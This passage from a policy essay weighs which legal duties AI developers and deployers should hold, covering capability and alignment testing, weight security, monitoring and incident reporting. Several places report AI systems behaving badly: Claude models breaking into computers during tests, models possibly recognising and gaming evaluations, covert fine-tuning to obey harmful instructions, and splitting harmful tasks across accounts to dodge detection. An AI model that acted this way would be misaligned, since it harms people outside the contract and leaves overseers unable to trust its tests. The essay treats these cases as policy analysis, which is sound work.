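A contract with a software firm cannot release the developer from these duties to the state, but the duties do little for an injured person. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Section 1427 of the New York act creates no private right to sue, and it lets a large developer still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Section 1424 preserves other legal claims, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and might use the violation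 as evidence of carelessness.

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 instead of the liability shield. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Before release, outsiders can test this only if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards off. The people whom a poor test would endanger have no contract with the developer or the deployers. If deployers shared the duty to test, each would prefer to let another pay for it.

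The test also has to allow for what customers will add. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements to finished models, such as fine-tuning. Most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A developer that tests only the bare model could therefore badly underestimate what the model will be able to do once customers have modified it.

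Others can check much of this work by repeating the tests, but they may still disagree about the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that models scored too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area for the tests to measure further progress. Testing whether a model gives correct steps for a known poison should be easier, because experts know the answer.

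Anthropic also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. A regulator or a court would need a right to see the originals. The California and New York laws help by requiring a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

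Testing matters most before an open release. Once the weights are public, anyone can test the model, but a bad result comes too late to stop the release. Under both state laws, "deploy" includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing the weights also triggers the duty to publish a risk summary.

### Paying someone else to test

Developers may sensibly hire specialists for this work. Suppose a developer hires a laboratory to test whether its model gives help with nerve agents, and the laboratory carelessly tests only in English. The model later gives a poisoner good instructions in another language. If the developer has a non-delegable duty to test, the laboratory's carelessness puts the developer in breach. The developer would not be liable under this doctrine if the laboratory had been careful and still missed something.

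The developer could try to recover the money from the laboratory. But a small non-profit could not pay much, and might stop doing such tests if developers demanded indemnities. The law could reasonably limit those indemnities to encourage more outside testing.

An auditor directed by the developer is not independent, so the developer should have two separate duties, to test and to let an independent auditor check its work. A favourable audit would be evidence that the developer took care, but it would not excuse poor testing, and the developer would not be responsible for the auditor's own mistakes.

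Anthropic has wavered on how far its evaluation partner's misconfiguration explains the break-ins by Claude models during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed these incidents and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. But according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. If the duty to test safely were non-delegable, Anthropic could not defend itself by blaming the partner.

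Evaluators may also lack independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence, but the objection is a good reason to keep the developer responsible even after an evaluator has given its approval.

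### Whether alignment testing can support a legal duty

Only the developer can train a model to behave as intended from the start, and a model that attacks strangers harms people who are not party to the contract. It is much less clear whether anyone can verify that the training worked.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

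Anthropic gives four grounds for its claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It considers the problem at best "unlikely" on any one of these grounds, but "very unlikely" on all four together. That inference is sound only if the four grounds would not fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, Anthropic could misjudge both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists this possibility, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument.

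Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

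The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers' doubts also fit an earlier review by METR (2026), which examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness could weaken it.

More access would only partly solve this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside the companies. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game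 the benchmark. She worries that plans for auditing are premature while companies make few claims precise enough for anyone to verify.

A legal duty to produce an aligned model would be unworkable for now, because experts could not agree on how to tell whether a developer had met it. A duty of reasonable care is more practical. It would require the developer to run the best available tests, disclose the results and their weaknesses, and act on what it found.

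Courts would not have to accept the industry's usual tests as sufficient. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By analogy, a developer could breach its duty by skipping a cheap alignment test that its competitors also skip. The comparison is imperfect because people knew that radios worked, whereas nobody is sure how well alignment tests work.

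Misalignment the developer already knows about is a firmer basis for a duty. Anthropic attributed the July incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. A court can ask what a developer did about a fault it had documented, even if nobody knows how to find every hidden fault.

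Supporters of core duties could go further and argue that weak tests are a reason for strict liability. If a developer has to pay for harm from misaligned behaviour even when its system passed today's tests, it has a reason to invent better tests, at least for harm it can afford to pay for.

A developer that publishes a model's weights should still be responsible for how it trained and tested that version, including whether it checked that the model's good behaviour persists after ordinary fine-tuning.

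### Securing the weights

Only the developer and any cloud company that hosts the model can protect secret weights from theft. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and hurt people who have never heard of the developer. Independent specialists can check the security by trying to break in. Because the developer chose the host, it should remain liable to the people harmed if the host is careless.

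The California and New York laws require large developers to describe and follow their practices for securing "unreleased" weights. This should include the weights of a model behind an API, since customers use the model without receiving its weights. The reporting rules are weaker. Under both laws, a theft of weights is in itself a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered the theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it on that ground. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to make an initial report on a serious security breach of this kind.

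This duty ends for any model whose weights the developer deliberately publishes, though the developer still has to secure its other models.

### Safeguards, monitoring and fine-tuning

A deployer can add its own protection against misuse. The software firm, for example, could block every question that is not about medicine. But a deployer usually cannot retrain the underlying model to refuse dangerous requests. And if 500 deployers had to provide the main safeguards, criminals would look for the one with the weakest filters, so one careless firm would be enough to let them get around the safeguards. The developer should therefore keep a duty to build reasonable safeguards into the model and its API.

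Verification has to continue after release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for harmful content. Anthropic then revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A single test before launch might not have revealed the gap.

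Monitoring across accounts is useful because each deployer sees only part of what someone is doing. A would-be attacker could ask a tutoring app about a chemical reaction, a shopping assistant about equipment and a coding tool about controlling a pump. Each question looks innocent on its own. If the three products use the same developer's API, the developer may be able to connect the questions.

Where a cloud host such as Amazon holds the prompts instead, the developer could still have a duty to make sure the host looks for such patterns. A regulator could test the monitoring by opening several accounts and spreading a suspicious task across them. The main objection is privacy, since a hospital has good reasons to keep patient data out of a developer's logs. A law should therefore specify which data the developer may keep and for how long, instead of requiring it to monitor everything.

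When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's service, the developer can screen both the training data and the resulting model. Checking the data alone is not enough. Williams and colleagues report that researchers have covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through an API to follow harmful instructions. Neither state law expressly requires developers to screen fine-tuning jobs.

Regulators would find it easier to supervise a few developers than all their customers. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect that the law will need to require the original developers to reduce the risks from modifications. They would only consider direct rules for a firm that modifies a model if the firm could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

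Most of these duties disappear with open weights, but the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test how easily others can undo that training, and decide not to publish the weights. Williams and colleagues note that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems in its modified version than a firm that fine-tunes through an API, so it is fair to expect more testing from a firm that downloads a model than from one that uses an API.

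### Warnings, updates and incident reports

The duty to warn should stay with the developer, because the developer knows what its own tests found. If a hospital's software supplier never hears about those findings, a patient may suffer. Warnings are easy to verify because they leave a written record. If the developer asks a distributor to pass a warning on and the distributor forgets, the developer has still failed to warn. If the hospital receives a clear warning and ignores it, it has breached its own duty.

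Existing law covers only some of these warnings. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to explain its model's capabilities and limitations. The state laws require the developer to disclose intended uses and restrictions and, if the developer is large, the results of catastrophic risk assessments. A developer could satisfy both state laws without telling anyone that its model often gets children's doses wrong.

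The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from the duty to inform downstream firms. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. That information need not include every known fault, so the exemption seems too broad. Publishing a warning takes very little effort, and it is one of the few ways a developer can still help people who have already downloaded its model.

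Only the developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Kierans and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where developers have a duty to patch their software. Because an update can invalidate a customer's own tests, the developer should give notice and time to retest unless the danger is urgent. If the model's weights are open, the developer can only publish a corrected version and explain what was wrong with the old one.

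Developers and deployers should each have to report what they know about an incident. A hospital that deploys an AI system sees the injured patient, while the developer may learn that the same error has happened at 40 hospitals. If one report satisfied both duties, each might wait for the other to file it.

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Both states require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and both let the public report incidents too. Public reports matter most for open models, because the developer has no logs from other people's copies.

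The definition of an incident is too narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception that defeats the developer's monitoring can count only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face would not clearly qualify. A useful reporting duty would cover serious unauthorised access to someone else's computers, even when nobody is physically hurt.

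### Duties that belong with the deployer

A developer cannot know whether its model is good enough for every possible job. The EU classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring tools as examples. The business that chooses the use is better placed to test the model for that use with its own staff, data and customers.

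*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent's good results at its developer's offices were a poor guide to how it would cope with a different group of customers. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, and after a poor start, an improved version did much better at the company's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

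Deployers also control an agent's permissions. In a similar trial, a business could cap the agent's spending at $100 or require a person to approve every purchase. The developer should make sure that these controls work and that the defaults are cautious, but it cannot decide how much money each customer can afford to risk.

The hospital can put a pharmacist on the ward to provide human review, while the developer can only recommend one. The hospital also knows which patients to notify about its use of an AI system, and an employer knows which applicants to notify. The developer usually does not know who these people are.

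Failure in any of these duties can hurt people outside the contract, so deployers should not be able to pass the duties on to developers either. A hospital that skipped its review cannot excuse itself to the patient by citing a developer's promise of accuracy. A developer that offers its own chatbot or runs its own agents is also the deployer and owes both sets of duties.

### How the duties compare

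The four camps disagree less about who should do the testing than about whether an injured person can sue over poor testing. Supporters of deployer liability could accept that developers owe the state a duty to test, since even the failed Illinois shield bill required a safety protocol. They would still object to letting a victim of fraud or poisoning sue the developer because the tests were poor. Supporters of contracts and ordinary negligence law would let a court decide that case without a special duty.

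In the table, "core duties", "divided fault", "deployer liability" and "ordinary law" stand for the four positions.

| Duty | Who should hold it, and why | What remains after open release | Where the positions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Developer, because only it can arrange the tests before release. | The developer answers for the tests it ran before publishing. | Deployer liability would not let victims of misuse sue over poor tests. |
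| Training and testing for alignment | Developer, but as a duty of reasonable care, because nobody can yet verify the result. | The developer answers for the version it published. | Some supporters of core duties would want strict liability, while ordinary law would require proof of carelessness. |
| Securing the weights | Developer, because it holds the weights or chooses who hosts them. | Nothing for the published model. | Divided fault would reduce the developer's share if a host was careless, but core duties would not. |
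| Misuse safeguards | Developer, because criminals would seek out the least careful deployer. | Training the model to refuse, and deciding whether to publish. | Deployer liability would hold only the criminal responsible. |
| Monitoring across accounts | Developer, working through any cloud host, because each deployer sees too little. | Almost nothing, because the developer has no logs. | Ordinary law would let contracts decide how much the developer monitors. |
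| Screening fine-tuning jobs | Developer, when it hosts the job and can test the result. | Testing before release how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. | Deployer liability would make the customer answer for its own changes. |
| Warning deployers | Developer, because it knows what its tests found. | Publishing known faults and new warnings. | Ordinary law would rely on contracts and negligence, while core duties would fix a minimum. |
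| Updating or withdrawing a model | Developer, for any model it can still change. | Publishing a correction and explaining the fault. | Divided fault would give a share to a deployer that ignored the correction. |
| Reporting incidents | Developer and deployer separately, because each sees different evidence. | Reporting what the developer learns from others. | There is little disagreement about reports to the state, but more about whether a late report should lead to damages. |
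| Fitness for the particular use | Deployer, because it chooses the use and can test it there. | The deployer's duty is unchanged. | Core duties and divided fault would add the developer if it promoted that use. |
| Permissions given to an agent | Deployer, because it decides what the agent can reach and spend. | The deployer also has to build or check the controls. | Deployer liability would excuse the developer even if the agent got round a sensible limit. |
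| Human review | Deployer, because it employs the reviewer and sets the workload. | The deployer's duty is unchanged. | Divided fault would reduce the developer's share if review failed, while core duties would still let the patient recover in full. |
| Notice to those affected | Deployer, because it knows who they are. | The deployer's duty is unchanged. | There is little disagreement unless the developer deals with those people directly. |
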